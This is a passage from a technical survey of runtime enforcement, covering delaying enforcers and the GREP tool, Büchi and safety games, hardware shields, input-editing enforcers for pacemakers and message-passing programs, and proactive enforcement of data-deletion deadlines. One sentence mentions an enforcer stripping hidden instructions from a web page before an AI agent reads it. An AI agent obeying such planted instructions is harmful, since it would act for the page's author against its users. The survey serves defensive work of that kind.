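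Once the enforcer reaches a safe state, it can keep the output compliant forever. An only-observable action leads from $S(\sigma)$ to a state in $S(\sigma)$ or $I(\sigma)$, and from either one the enforcer can reach a safe state by waiting or releasing stored actions. A new delayable action only lengthens the memory, which never makes a safe state unsafe because the enforcer can ignore the addition. The enforcer is optimal because releasing more would leave it outside $S$, where the environment could force a violation, and another after every repair, until no stored action could help.

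### Which inputs make enforcement possible

Renard and colleagues call a policy enforceable if some compliant enforcer is sound for it on every input. Many policies fail this requirement only because of what may happen at the very beginning of a run. The journal version therefore also defines the set of inputs after which the enforcer can guarantee the policy:

$$\mathrm{Pre}(\varphi)=\{\sigma \mid G(\mathrm{Reach}(\sigma|_{\Sigma_u}),\,\sigma|_{\Sigma_c})\neq\emptyset\}\cdot\Sigma^*$$

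$\varphi$ is the policy, and $\mathrm{Reach}$ gives the state that a trace leads to from the initial state. Until the guarantee begins, the enforcer releases the only-observable actions and keeps all the delayable ones in memory, so the formula separates the two. The final $\Sigma^*$ makes the guarantee permanent once it begins. An engineer can therefore ask when a policy becomes enforceable, whereas Basin and colleagues' test gives a single result for the whole policy.

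### The shared storage device

The storage example has four actions. Auth authorizes the program to write, LockOn and LockOff report that another user has locked or unlocked the device, and Write is the program's own request. In the journal version, only Write is delayable. The policy automaton starts in the "not authorized" state:

| State | Accepting? | After Auth | After LockOn | After LockOff | After Write |
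|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not authorized | no | Unlocked | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Unlocked | yes | Unlocked | Locked | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| Locked | yes | Locked | Locked | Unlocked | Violated |
| Violated | no | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Only-observable actions taken in "unlocked" or "locked" can lead only to these two states, so both are safe whatever the memory contains. Once the program has its authorization, the enforcer can always uphold the policy by releasing writes only when the device is unlocked.

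The starting state isn't safe, and the outcome depends on which action arrives first. If Auth arrives first, the guarantee begins immediately. If LockOn or LockOff does, the enforcer has to let it through, and the automaton enters "violated", after which nothing can repair the run. If Write does, the enforcer holds it, and the outcome remains undecided until Auth, LockOn or LockOff arrives. Renard and colleagues therefore obtain $\mathrm{Pre}(\varphi)=\text{Write}^*\cdot\text{Auth}\cdot\Sigma^*$, meaning any number of writes, then Auth, then anything.

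The 2015 paper classifies Auth as delayable, which changes the result for a run that begins with a write. The enforcer holds the write, and when Auth arrives, it joins the queue behind the write. The enforcer can't release the write first, because that would violate the policy, and it can't release Auth first, because compliance keeps delayable actions in order. The run therefore never becomes compliant. The enforcer has more control over Auth than before, but it can guarantee the policy on fewer inputs. Khoury and Hallé's result that more control never hurts doesn't hold in this framework, because the enforcer has to keep each additional delayable action in order. An enforcer that could drop the early write would avoid the problem, and Renard and colleagues say that adding deletion or reordering would require only a few changes to their definitions.

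The automaton is also stricter than the rule it is meant to express. The rule restricts writing, so it doesn't forbid a user from locking the device before the program is authorized. If an engineer replaces the "not authorized" state with two accepting states, one for an unlocked device and one for a locked device, the lock signals only switch between them. The enforcer can then hold writes until it has seen Auth and the device is unlocked, and the policy is enforceable from the start. When a policy fails because of its first few actions, it's worth checking whether those actions need to be forbidden.

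### Adding time

The timed version of the policy also requires a program to wait at least two time units after an unlock before it writes. Renard and colleagues describe such policies with a *timed automaton*, which has one or more clocks that advance at the same rate. A transition can require a clock to have a certain value and can reset a clock to zero. This policy uses one clock, $x$, which starts at zero. Every LockOff after authorization resets it, and a write in the "unlocked" state complies only if $x\geq 2$. An earlier write leads to "violated".

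Basin and colleagues measure time in ticks, which the enforcer can observe but not control. Here time is continuous, so an action can occur at time 6.5, and the passage of time isn't an action. The enforcer also needs its own timer, because it may have to release a write when no action arrives.

Whenever a new action arrives, the enforcer schedules as many of the actions in its memory as possible, at the earliest possible times. If an action it can only observe arrives before all the scheduled actions have been released, the enforcer puts the unreleased ones back in its memory and computes a new schedule.

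In one example run, the program is authorized at time 1. A user unlocks the device at 5, the program requests a write at 6, and the user locks the device at 6.5 and unlocks it again at 9.

| Time | Arrives | Enforcer outputs | State | Clock $x$ | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auth | Auth | Unlocked | 1 | empty |
| 5 | LockOff | LockOff | Unlocked | 0 | empty |
| 6 | Write | nothing | Unlocked | 1 | Write, scheduled for 7 |
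| 6.5 | LockOn | LockOn | Locked | 1.5 | Write, not scheduled |
| 9 | LockOff | LockOff | Unlocked | 0 | Write, scheduled for 11 |
| 11 | nothing | Write | Unlocked | 2 | empty |

At 11 the device is unlocked and the clock has reached 2, so the write complies. Without the authorization at the beginning, the unlock at 5 would have led to "violated", and the enforcer would have held the write forever.

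If the user had locked the device again at 10, the enforcer would have postponed the write once more. The policy does not guarantee that the write ever happens, or that the program still needs it when it does.

The timed framework uses a weaker form of soundness. The output may fail to satisfy the policy for a while, as long as it eventually satisfies it and continues to if no new actions arrive. Renard and colleagues chose this form because it makes more policies enforceable and allows longer outputs. This form isn't suitable for a policy under which even a brief lapse does harm, unless the automaton treats every such lapse as permanent.

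### What delay can and cannot repair

An enforcer can correct an action that comes too early by delaying it. For the login rule, it could hold an early login until three time units have passed since the last failure, instead of refusing it as a blocking enforcer would. If another failure occurred in the meantime, the enforcer would have to restart the count.

An enforcer cannot correct an action that comes too early if it can only observe that action. Renard and colleagues give the example of a policy that allows two actions, *a* and *b*, only from time 2 onwards. If the enforcer can delay both, it holds them until time 2. If *a* is only observable and occurs at time 1, no enforcer can correct the run.

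Delay doesn't help with actions that come too late, so the delivery rule remains out of reach.

Preferring the longest output can also make a program wait longer than necessary. In another example from the journal version, no write may occur before time 2, a write between 2 and 4 rules out all later writes, and a first write from time 4 onwards allows any number of others. The program attempts writes at 1 and 1.5. An earlier method by Pinisetty and colleagues would release the first write at 2 and could then never release the second. The optimal enforcer waits and releases both at 4. But it can't foresee requests, so if the second came at 2.5, the enforcer would already have released the first at 2 and could never release the second.

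### Enforcement as a game

The enforcer described so far has to work out its options while the system runs. *Runtime Enforcement Using Büchi Games* (2017) moves much of this work to before the system runs by treating enforcement as a game between the enforcer and its environment. *GREP* (Renard, Rollet and Falcone, 2017) extends the method to timed policies and presents a tool for it. *Runtime enforcement of timed properties using games* (Rollet, Renard and Falcone, 2020) gives the full theory.

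A position in the game consists of the state of the policy automaton, the range in which the clocks lie, the contents of the memory, and whose turn it is. On its turn, the enforcer can release the first stored action and move again, or pass the turn to the environment. The environment can send an action that the enforcer can only observe, send one that the enforcer can delay, or let time pass.

The enforcer wins a *Büchi game* if play returns to accepting positions infinitely often. A real input may be finite, so the game models the end of the input as the environment doing nothing forever. Play then stays at the same point, and the enforcer wins only if the automaton is in an accepting state there. A position is winning if the enforcer has a strategy that wins from it whatever the environment does.

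GREP makes three computations before the system starts:

1. It divides the infinitely many clock values into finitely many ranges, called *zones*. Zones are a standard tool for analyzing timed automata, but GREP needs a stricter kind. Usually it is enough that some clock value in one zone can lead to the next zone. Here all of them must, since the enforcer has to be certain where a move will take it.
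2. It combines the zones with the possible contents of the memory and the two players' turns to form the game graph. The memory has no upper limit, so GREP computes a finite set of contents that is sufficient for finding the best strategy.
3. It finds the winning positions.

For the timed storage policy, only the "not authorized" and "unlocked" states need two zones, $x<2$ and $x\geq 2$, so there are six combinations of state and zone. Each position in the graph combines one of these with the number of writes in memory (zero, one or two) and the player who moves next, which gives 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 positions. The enforcer wins from the 18 positions in which the device is "unlocked" or "locked". From the other 18, the environment can prevent the enforcer from ever satisfying the policy.

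While the system runs, GREP keeps track of its position in the graph. Once it reaches a winning position, it makes only moves that lead to other winning positions, so it never has to recheck whether a state is safe. By default, it chooses among these moves by exploring the possible schedules for the stored actions and picking the one that releases the most actions, as early as possible. This search can grow exponentially with the number of stored actions. A faster mode releases each action as soon as the resulting position is winning. For many policies the two modes give the same output. In the example with writes at 2 and 4, however, the faster mode would release one write at 2 and lose the other.

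Renard and colleagues print the log of one run on the storage policy. The program asks to write at time 0, receives authorization at 1, and asks to write again at 2. GREP holds the first write and releases both at 2, since the clock has been running from zero. A third request arrives at 4, while the device is locked. The user unlocks the device at 5, locks it at 6 and unlocks it again at 7, and GREP releases the write at 9. The log ends with an empty memory and the verdict "WIN", which means that the output satisfies the policy.

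### How fast GREP is

Renard and colleagues compared GREP with TiPEX, the tool that *On the Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties* presents and the only other one they knew of that enforces timed policies of this kind. They used three policies supplied with TiPEX:

- Two *r* actions must be at least 5 time units apart.
- The first *r* must be followed by a *g* at least 6 time units later.
- Every grant must be followed by a release within 15 to 20 time units, with no other grant in between.

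The experiment comparing GREP with TiPEX used 100 random inputs of 1,000 actions for each policy, with 100 runs of GREP on each input. TiPEX was so slow that it had to be tested with fewer inputs and runs. The experiment measured the median time between reading one action and reading the next.

GREP handled many actions in less than 10 microseconds, while TiPEX needed at least a millisecond. On the second and third policies, TiPEX also took increasingly long to handle some actions as the input went on. GREP slowed down on some inputs for the first policy because the number of schedules to explore grew with the number of stored actions. The faster mode reduced this slowdown.

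Renard and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference comes from the programming languages. GREP is written in C and TiPEX in Python, which is usually much slower, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the game. It also doesn't test GREP in the situation it was designed for. TiPEX can't handle only-observable actions, so all the actions in the three policies were delayable. The measurements show that an enforcer can look up precomputed decisions within microseconds for small policies, but they don't show how the game graph grows when a policy has many only-observable actions, clocks or states.

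### Limits on automata and memory

GREP requires automata to be deterministic and complete, so that exactly one transition applies to each action at any moment. Its behavior is undefined if the automaton isn't deterministic. A general method without this restriction seems unlikely. Lasota, Lehaut and colleagues (2026) prove in *One-clock synthesis problems* that finding a winning strategy is undecidable in timed games where a nondeterministic automaton defines who wins, even when the automaton has a single clock.

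A real enforcer also has limited memory. If a user locks the storage device and never unlocks it, the program's writes accumulate until the enforcer has no room for another. It can't release them without violating the policy, so it has to drop a write or stop accepting requests. *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement* (Shankar, Rollet and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with enforcers that can suppress actions as well as delay them. A 2024 journal version adds an analysis of probabilities and performance. It is the latest work on enforcement in the MaRDI portal's incomplete list of publications, *Antoine Rollet*. GREP doesn't appear to have had a direct successor since 2025.

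## Correcting outputs when the environment chooses the inputs

Traffic lights, pacemakers and many hardware circuits are *reactive systems*. They run in short cycles, and in each cycle they read an input from the environment and have to produce an output. An enforcer with a memory can hold a write until the storage device is unlocked, but an enforcer for a reactive system can't halt the system or delay its output. A traffic light, for example, can't go dark while its enforcer waits. The enforcer can only replace a bad output with a safe one in the same cycle.

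An enforcer that can block actions gains nothing from also being able to replace them. Here the enforcer can't block actions, so a policy fails as soon as the system reaches a point where every possible output violates it.

### Enforceability as a game

In each cycle, the environment chooses an input $x$, and then the enforcer sets the output $y$. The policy automaton moves from its current state $q$ to $\delta(q,x,y)$. This is a *safety game*, which the enforcer wins if the automaton never enters a violating state. Unlike in the game for delayed actions, the enforcer can't pass its turn.

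The states from which the enforcer can win form the *winning region* $W$. It is the largest set of non-violating states such that

$$\forall q\in W\ \ \forall x\ \ \exists y:\ \delta(q,x,y)\in W$$

From every state in $W$, each input must have an output that keeps the run in $W$. An enforcer can therefore keep the system safe forever if and only if the initial state is in $W$. A program can find $W$ by backward deletion, as in supervisory control, but here it deletes a state if, for some input, no output leads to a remaining state.

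### A door that must not close on a person

The order of the two moves matters. Suppose a cold-storage room has an automatic door. In each cycle, a sensor reports whether the doorway is occupied or clear, and the controller sets the door to open or closed. The door must not close on a person, but it has to close whenever the doorway is clear, to keep the cold in:

| Input | Output "open" | Output "closed" |
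|---|---|---|
| occupied | complies | violation |
| clear | violation | complies |

If the enforcer chooses the output after seeing the sensor reading, it can always pick the output that complies. If it must choose first, no enforcer can uphold the policy, because a person may appear after it chooses "closed" and the doorway may be empty after it chooses "open". Enforcement requires a safe output for every input ($\forall x\,\exists y$) when the enforcer chooses second, but a single output that is safe for all inputs ($\exists y\,\forall x$) when it chooses first.

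If the policy only forbids closing the door on a person, an enforcer that moves first can uphold it by always keeping the door open. But it then overrides every command to close the door, even when nobody is there, so it isn't transparent.

The real order of inputs and outputs may differ from the order in the model. *Synchronous* models assume that a system reacts instantly to its input. If the door takes a second to close and someone steps into the doorway after the sensor reading, the environment has in effect moved last. An engineer then has to either model the output as chosen before the input or let the sensor stop the door while it is moving.

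### Reactive safety

Policies for reactive systems may contain promises without a deadline, which make them more than safety properties in the ordinary sense. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Reactive Safety*, show that the environment's control over the inputs can turn such a promise into an immediate requirement. Their example is a coffee machine with two rules:

- After someone presses the coffee button, the machine must either signal a failure in its next output or eventually brew coffee.
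- After someone presses the emergency button, the machine must stop brewing at its next output and never brew again.

Together, these rules don't form an ordinary safety property, because a machine that owes a coffee can still brew it later, however long it has already taken. But suppose the machine's next output contains neither coffee nor a failure signal. The user can now press the emergency button, after which the machine can't brew the coffee without breaking the second rule. A machine that complies whatever the user does must therefore never owe a coffee. It has to respond at once, and that requirement is an ordinary safety property. (Ehlers and Finkbeiner conclude that the response has to be a failure signal. Under the usual meaning of "eventually", which includes the present moment, their formula also allows the machine to brew at once.)

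The general definition represents a system as a tree, where each branch is a possible sequence of inputs and each node carries the system's output at that point. A policy is a *reactive safety property* if the tree of every non-compliant system contains a finite path such that any system with that path is also non-compliant. Once a run has followed such a path, no strategy for the later outputs guarantees compliance whatever the inputs, although the run may still comply if the inputs are favorable.

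Every ordinary safety property is also a reactive safety property, but some reactive safety properties are not ordinary safety properties, as the coffee machine example shows. Ehlers and Finkbeiner prove that reactive safety is the largest class of policies that can be checked by testing each run of a system against some ordinary safety property. A rule that the system must react differently to input 0 than to input 1 is not in this class, because a monitor can observe only one of the two reactions in any run.

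When every trace is possible, $(U,O)$-safety, the generalized notion of safety used for blocking, is narrower than ordinary safety because it excludes policies that an only-observable action can break. Reactive safety is broader than ordinary safety and doesn't exclude them. For example, the rule "nobody may ever stand in the doorway" is a reactive safety property because every system is non-compliant from the start, but no choice of outputs can uphold it. Showing that a policy is $(U,O)$-safe therefore establishes most of what is needed to show that blocking can enforce it, while showing that a policy is reactively safe only reduces the question to a safety game that still has to be solved.

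The test for reactive safety is also harder than the one for blocking, as the complexity classes given earlier indicate. Ehlers and Finkbeiner translate the policy into a deterministic automaton. If the policy is written as a formula, the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. They then delete the states from which no system can guarantee compliance, and look for a remaining loop that would violate the policy if repeated forever. The automaton for the coffee machine has six states. The deletion removes the state in which a coffee is due after an emergency. The state in which a coffee is due before any emergency then becomes unreachable. No forbidden loop remains, so the policy passes.

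No method can be much faster for all formulas, because the test can also decide whether some system can satisfy a given formula, which is itself a hard problem. This works by adding to the formula the requirement that some new output occur infinitely often. The combined policy fails the test if some system can satisfy the original formula, and passes if none can, because every system is then non-compliant from the start.

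### Shields

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) use safety games to build enforcers for hardware. Their enforcer, a *shield*, is a small circuit that reads the inputs and outputs of a larger design and corrects the outputs in the same cycle. They intend it for designs that are too complex to verify or that come from a supplier who doesn't share the source code. A program generates the shield from a few critical rules and needs no information about how the design works.

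One of their examples is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may have to coordinate with other lights, respond to pedestrians and optimize traffic flow, but the shield enforces only three rules:

1. The two roads never have green at the same time.
2. Both roads have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
3. Green never passes directly from one road to the other without a phase in which both have red.

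A shield for the first two rules needs no memory and takes three logic gates. For the third rule, the shield has to store which road last had green. Red for both roads is safe in every state and for every input, so the enforcer can always win this game.

A shield that showed red to both roads forever would also satisfy all three rules. Bloem and colleagues therefore require the shield to deviate from the design only when necessary, and then as little as possible. The shield copies the design's output as long as that output keeps the run in the winning region.

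After a correction, it may be unclear what the design should do next. Suppose the farm road has green and the design gives green to both roads. The shield can correct this to green for the farm road only or to red for both, but it cannot determine which a correct design would have chosen, so it tracks both possibilities. If the design next gives green to the highway alone, that would be another error if the farm road had stayed green, but not if both roads had turned red, so the shield accepts it.

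To test the shield, Bloem and colleagues added two bugs to a published controller. At step 7 of their run, the controller switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway, and the shield changed the output to red for both. From step 8 on, the shield copied the controller's outputs again. At step 12, an emergency vehicle approached and the controller kept the farm road's light green. The shield again changed the output to red for both roads and returned to copying in the next step.

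### How far a shield may deviate

This shield is *1-stabilizing*, because it deviates only in the step where the design makes an error. In general, a *k-stabilizing* shield may deviate for up to $k$ consecutive steps, including the step of the error. If the design makes another error during this recovery period, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer has to stay close to the design's outputs. Bloem and colleagues justify this by assuming that errors are rare. They also describe a variant that restarts the recovery period instead.

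For some policies, the recovery period cannot be limited. Suppose a design must commit in the first step to one of two output patterns and keep to it forever. If its first output fits neither, the shield has to pick one, and the design may then follow the other. The shield would then have to override every later output because of a single error. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) handles such policies with a shield that relies on the design's cooperation to recover as soon as possible.

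The shield also has to act before the environment can make a violation unavoidable. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the output should match the input. A mismatch doesn't itself violate the policy, but the next input alone then determines whether a violation follows. The shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it has to correct the mismatch immediately, even though the next input might have been harmless. It therefore enforces a stricter policy than the one specified, as the enforcer for the confidential file did. If the initial state is outside the winning region, no shield can guarantee the policy.

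A correction changes a design's output but not its internal state. Bloem and colleagues show this with a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection. After a four-part transfer starts, no other access may start until it ends. They planted a bug that makes the arbiter finish counting one part too early. The shield suppresses the premature start of the next transfer, but the arbiter proceeds as if that transfer were running and starts nothing else until it has counted four more parts. The run complies with the rule, but the connection carries no new transfer during that time.

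### The cost of generating a shield

Generating the traffic light shield took a fraction of a second, and the result had 5 memory cells and 41 gates. More rules can make the computation much slower, because the program has to consider sets of states that the design might be in, and the number of such sets grows exponentially. Bloem and colleagues combined rules for the bus arbiter on a computer with 8 GB of memory:

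| Rules combined | States | Recovery period $k$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 2 | 7.8 seconds |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 2 | 65 seconds |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 2 | 242 seconds |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | unknown | over an hour |

The time doesn't depend only on the number of states. The combination with 8 states took far longer than the one with 12, partly because it has twice as many outputs and needs a longer recovery period. Two other combinations ran for more than an hour without a result.

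Longer deadlines can also greatly increase the time and size. For one common pattern, which requires a response within a fixed number of steps, raising the limit from 12 to 16 increased the time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and the size from 2,901 to 13,140 gates. Two other patterns took only about half a minute with a limit of 256. Bloem and colleagues expect most systems to have only a few, simple critical rules, so that the slow cases rarely matter. Their tool was a prototype that they hadn't optimized for speed.

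### Editing inputs as well as outputs

A shield leaves inputs alone, even if a faulty sensor produces them. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, place the enforcer on both sides of the program, so that it can also change what the program reads. In each cycle, the enforcer does the following:

1. It reads the input. If at least one output would be safe with this input, it passes the input on. Otherwise it substitutes an input for which a safe output exists.
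2. It runs the program on that input.
3. It reads the program's output, and replaces it if the combination of input and output would break the policy.

The enforcer has to handle inputs and outputs together. Two separate enforcers, one observing only inputs and the other only outputs, cannot enforce a rule that a certain input and a certain output must not coincide.

Pinisetty and colleagues prove that a safety property is enforceable in this way exactly when every non-violating state has at least one pair of input and output that leads to another non-violating state. (They consider only states that some run can reach.) This is a much weaker condition than the one in the safety game:

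| What the enforcer controls | What each state needs |
|---|---|
| The output, fixed before the input arrives | one output that is safe for every input |
| The output, settled after the input arrives | a safe output for every input |
| Both the input and the output | one safe pair of input and output |

If a state has no safe pair, the enforcer will sometimes get stuck there, because transparency requires it to let a compliant run reach that state. Pinisetty and colleagues then delete the state and repeat the check, which gives a stricter policy unless the initial state is also deleted.

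The method was tested on a pacemaker program connected to a simulated heart with deliberately faulty signals. One rule forbids signals from the upper and lower chambers from arriving at the same time, and the enforcer upholds it by editing the input. Another forbids the pacemaker from stimulating both chambers at the same time, and the enforcer upholds it by editing the output. On a 1 GHz processor, the average time per cycle rose from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds, or 12%. Across the eight test programs, the percentage increase ranged from 12% to 39% and was smallest for the largest programs. These figures show that the enforcer is fast enough for short cycles, but they don't measure whether the edited signals lead to better treatment.

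When two signals that must not coincide arrive together, the enforcer may pass on either one or neither. Pinisetty and colleagues pick among the permitted inputs at random, though the choice can also be fixed in advance so that the enforcer always behaves the same way. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), on the computers that run industrial machinery, uses random choice too when its enforcers insert a safe action. Random choice treats all permitted inputs as equally good, but only some of them may match what the heart or the machine is doing.

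### Handling inputs at the system's boundary

Programs that exchange messages often have more control over inputs than a pacemaker does, because they can decide when to accept one. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2023), in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, study an enforcer at the boundary of such a program. The program receives messages through ports and can leave a port closed, but the environment chooses what each message contains. The enforcer can suppress, change or add outputs. For inputs it has four options, which look different from the two sides:

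| What the enforcer does | What the program receives | What the environment sees |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the input by hiding the port | nothing, so it may get stuck | a port that doesn't accept messages |
| Supplies a default input | a value that nobody sent | nothing |
| Replaces the input | a different value, or the same value on another port | its own message accepted |
| Accepts the input and suppresses it | nothing | its own message accepted |

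*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* explains why blocking has to happen at the port. Once the program has opened the port and the environment has sent an invalid value, it may be too late to prevent the violation. But if a policy allowed some values on a port and forbade others, hiding the port would block the allowed values too. Aceto and colleagues therefore consider only policies that don't restrict which values an input may carry. A policy can forbid a second request on a port, but it can't forbid only requests that contain a certain word. For the safety properties they study, they prove that an enforcer only needs to suppress outputs, block inputs and supply default inputs.

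Their enforcers must be sound and *eventually transparent*. Eventual transparency means that if a system breaks the policy, the enforcer must stop interfering once it has dealt with the error and the rest of the system's behavior complies. An enforcer that suppresses a server's duplicate answer and all its later output is sound but not eventually transparent.

Default inputs keep a program running, but they can have odd results. In one example, a server must answer each request before it accepts another on the same port. A faulty server uses up the first message as a startup signal and then waits for a second. The enforcer blocks the second request and supplies a default value in its place. The exchange complies with the policy, but the client receives an answer computed from the default value instead of from its request.

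### What an edited input leaves unchanged

Changing an input affects what the program computes next, but it doesn't undo the event the input reported. Suppose the cold-storage door has a rule that the doorway must never be occupied. An enforcer that can only correct outputs can't uphold this rule. According to Pinisetty and colleagues' condition, a two-way enforcer can, because "clear" is always a permitted input. Whenever the sensor reports a person, the enforcer changes the reading to "clear". The controller then closes the door on the person, but the edited trace contains no violation.

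This is the same mistake as marking users' consent as causable because the enforcer can write to the consent records. The enforcer controls only the record of the event. For a policy about the world, an engineer should therefore count a sensor reading as editable only if there is good reason to think the reading is wrong and the substitute is closer to the truth. Pinisetty and colleagues have such cases in mind when they mention sensors that fail or are attacked.

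Some policies restrict what the program reads. If a rule forbids a program from processing a malicious message, removing the message satisfies the rule completely. Even then, the protection covers only that program. For example, an enforcer that strips hidden instructions from a web page before an AI agent reads it does not change the page for anyone else.

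## Meeting deadlines by causing actions before the clock ticks

An enforcer that can only block actions can't stop a system from breaking a policy by doing nothing. For example, a system that must delete personal data within 30 days of a user's request breaks this policy if it doesn't act in time. The enforcer can't uphold a stricter policy by blocking the requests either, because users can file them without its approval. But if the enforcer can cause the deletion, it can do so just before the last permitted day ends, so the next clock tick doesn't violate the policy.

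Hublet and colleagues distinguish *provisions*, which depend only on what has happened so far, from *obligations*, which depend on what happens later. The lawfulness policy, which requires consent or a legal ground for each use of personal data, is a provision. The deletion policy is an obligation, and it needs a *proactive* enforcer, which can issue commands at any time, not just in reply to an action.

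The backward deletion algorithm from supervisory control gives different results when the enforcer can cause actions as well as block them. An automaton for a single item has an idle state and one state for each number of days since the request, from 0 to 30. With blocking alone, the algorithm removes all of these states, as it did for the delivery rule when the enforcer could only observe requests. If the enforcer can also cause a deletion before any tick, it can return the automaton from "30 days" to idle in time, so "30 days" is safe and the algorithm removes only the violation state.

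### Working out the action from the policy

Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt proposed this kind of enforcement in *In the Nick of Time* (2016). They contrast it with earlier approaches, which compensated for violations afterwards and relied on the policy's author to specify the remedies. Their enforcer prevents violations with the system's existing functions, such as its delete command, and deduces from the policy which ones to use.

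They write policies as *dynamic condition response graphs*, or DCR graphs. *Declarative Event-Based Workflow as Distributed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (2011) defines such a graph as events joined by four kinds of arrows. A condition arrow means that one event must happen before another can. A response arrow means that after one event, another must follow. The other two kinds include an event in the process or exclude it. *Contracts for Cross-organizational Workflows as Timed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (Hildebrandt, Mukkamala and colleagues, 2013) added deadlines. The deletion policy then needs only a response arrow from "request" to "delete" with a limit of 30 days, and the graph's state records which responses are still due.

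Meeting a deadline may take more than one action. Suppose a condition arrow requires the system to archive an invoice before it deletes the customer's data. The enforcer then has to cause both actions, in that order. If the condition is instead that a manager approves the deletion, the enforcer may reach the last day with no permitted way to delete the data. Hildebrandt and colleagues give examples of deadlines that create such dead ends, including *time-locks*, in which time can't advance without breaking the policy.

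An engineer therefore needs to check the whole graph, not just whether the enforcer can cause the final action. *In the Nick of Time* proves that a program can always decide whether a DCR policy is enforceable, and gives a simpler sufficient condition that takes only polynomial time to check. It also gives an algorithm that starts from the current state and finds a sequence of actions to discharge the obligations about to fall due. In the journal article *Proactive Enforcement of Provisions and Obligations*, Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) first explain the principles with finite automata and then adapt them to DCR graphs. For both, they show how to test a policy and construct its enforcer.

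Neither language has the variables that data protection rules need, so Hublet and colleagues brought proactive enforcement to metric first-order temporal logic.

### When the enforcer can give commands

In Hublet and colleagues' 2024 model, the system and the enforcer communicate on three occasions:

| Occasion | What the enforcer receives | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system performs suppressible actions | the actions the system is about to perform | drop any of them and perform causable actions |
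| After the system performs other actions | the actions it has just performed | perform causable actions |
| Before each clock tick | the time | perform causable actions |

The first two kinds of order are *reactive commands*. If the system reports a set of actions $D$, the enforcer replies with a set $D_S$ to suppress and a set $D_C$ to cause, and the system then performs

$$(D\setminus D_S)\cup D_C$$

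On the second occasion, $D_S$ is always empty because it is too late to suppress anything. The third kind of order is a *proactive command*, which the enforcer need not send.

The third occasion guarantees the enforcer at least one chance to act before time moves on, even if the system is silent. By then the enforcer has received every report for the current time unit, so it can determine whether the system has met the deadline by itself. This matters for transparency because if the system were going to delete an item late on the last permitted day, an enforcer that stepped in that morning would change a compliant run.

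The model assumes that the system carries out commands and that the exchange finishes before the clock ticks. An engineer has to confirm both assumptions for the installed system.

### A deletion request on day 10

In the earlier example, a user asks on day 10 for an item to be deleted, and the system reports nothing more until day 50, when it uses a different item.

The enforcer's memory consists of obligations for the future. One is permanent and states that the deletion policy must continue to hold. The request adds a second, which on day $t$ reads

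$$\Diamond_{\le 40-t}\ \mathit{delete}(\text{the item})$$

On day 10, the enforcer has 30 days left to make this true. Each day it rewrites the obligation with a smaller limit:

| Day | Occasion | Days left | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | the system reports the request | 30 | changes nothing |
| 10 | before the tick | 30 | no command |
| 11 | before the tick | 29 | no command |
| 12 to 38 | before each tick | 28 to 2 | no command |
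| 39 | before the tick | 1 | no command |
| 40 | before the tick | 0 | proactive command to delete the item |
| 41 to 49 | before each tick | none pending | no command |
| 50 | the system reports the use | none pending | changes nothing |

The enforcer could have ordered the deletion on any day from 10 to 40, but only on day 40 does it have no alternative. The final trace contains an extra step on that day, with the deletion as its only action. If the system had deleted the item itself on day 25, the obligation would have disappeared and the enforcer would never have sent a command. (The table covers only the deletion policy, so it leaves out the suppression of the use on day 50.)

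Waiting this long leaves no time for a second attempt if the delete command fails. An engineer could set the limit at 29 days to leave a day to retry, but the enforcer would then interfere with some runs that comply with the original policy.

Some obligations require the enforcer to act before the deadline. Suppose that after a security breach, a system must inform its users within three days and keep a live log running until it does. The enforcer can send the notice but can't keep the log running. If the log stops on the second day, the enforcer must send the notice at once. Otherwise it can wait until the end of the third day.

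### Checking a policy part by part

Before enforcement begins, the enforcer's tool has to check that the policy is enforceable. Hublet and colleagues proved in 2022 that no program can do this correctly for every formula in their logic, or even for every formula that doesn't depend on the future. Such a program could decide whether an arbitrary first-order formula is always true, which is undecidable.

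Their 2024 method is a set of *typing rules*, which assign a type to each part of a formula and combine the types from the inside out. A formula has type C, for "causable", if the enforcer has a way to make it true, and type S, for "suppressible", if it has a way to make it false. A policy passes if the whole formula has type C. Here are the most important rules:

| Formula | Has type C if | Has type S if |
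|---|---|---|
| an action | the enforcer can cause it | the enforcer can suppress it |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $\varphi$ has type S | $\varphi$ has type C |
| $\varphi\land\psi$ | both parts have type C | at least one part has type S |
| $\Diamond_{\le b}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ has type C and $b$ is finite | $\varphi$ has type S |
| $\exists x.\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ has type C | $\varphi$ has type S and the trace so far supplies every relevant $x$ |

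Negation swaps the two types because making "not $\varphi$" true means making $\varphi$ false.

The enforcer can make a conjunction false by making either part false, but it has to make both parts true for the conjunction to be true. This can take several rounds, because one command may create the need for another. Suppose a policy requires the system to delete an item and also to notify a partner of every deletion. After causing the deletion, the enforcer also has to cause the notice. It therefore checks both parts again after each change until neither requires further action.

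The enforcer needs a finite limit to make "eventually $\varphi$" true, because without one it could postpone the action forever. It would never miss a deadline, but the infinite run would violate the policy. Hublet and colleagues point out that the enforcer could choose its own deadline, but that whoever writes the policy might as well include one. The enforcer needs no limit to make "eventually $\varphi$" false, since it can suppress $\varphi$ whenever it comes up. "Always $\varphi$" is short for "not eventually not $\varphi$", so it has type C whenever $\varphi$ does.

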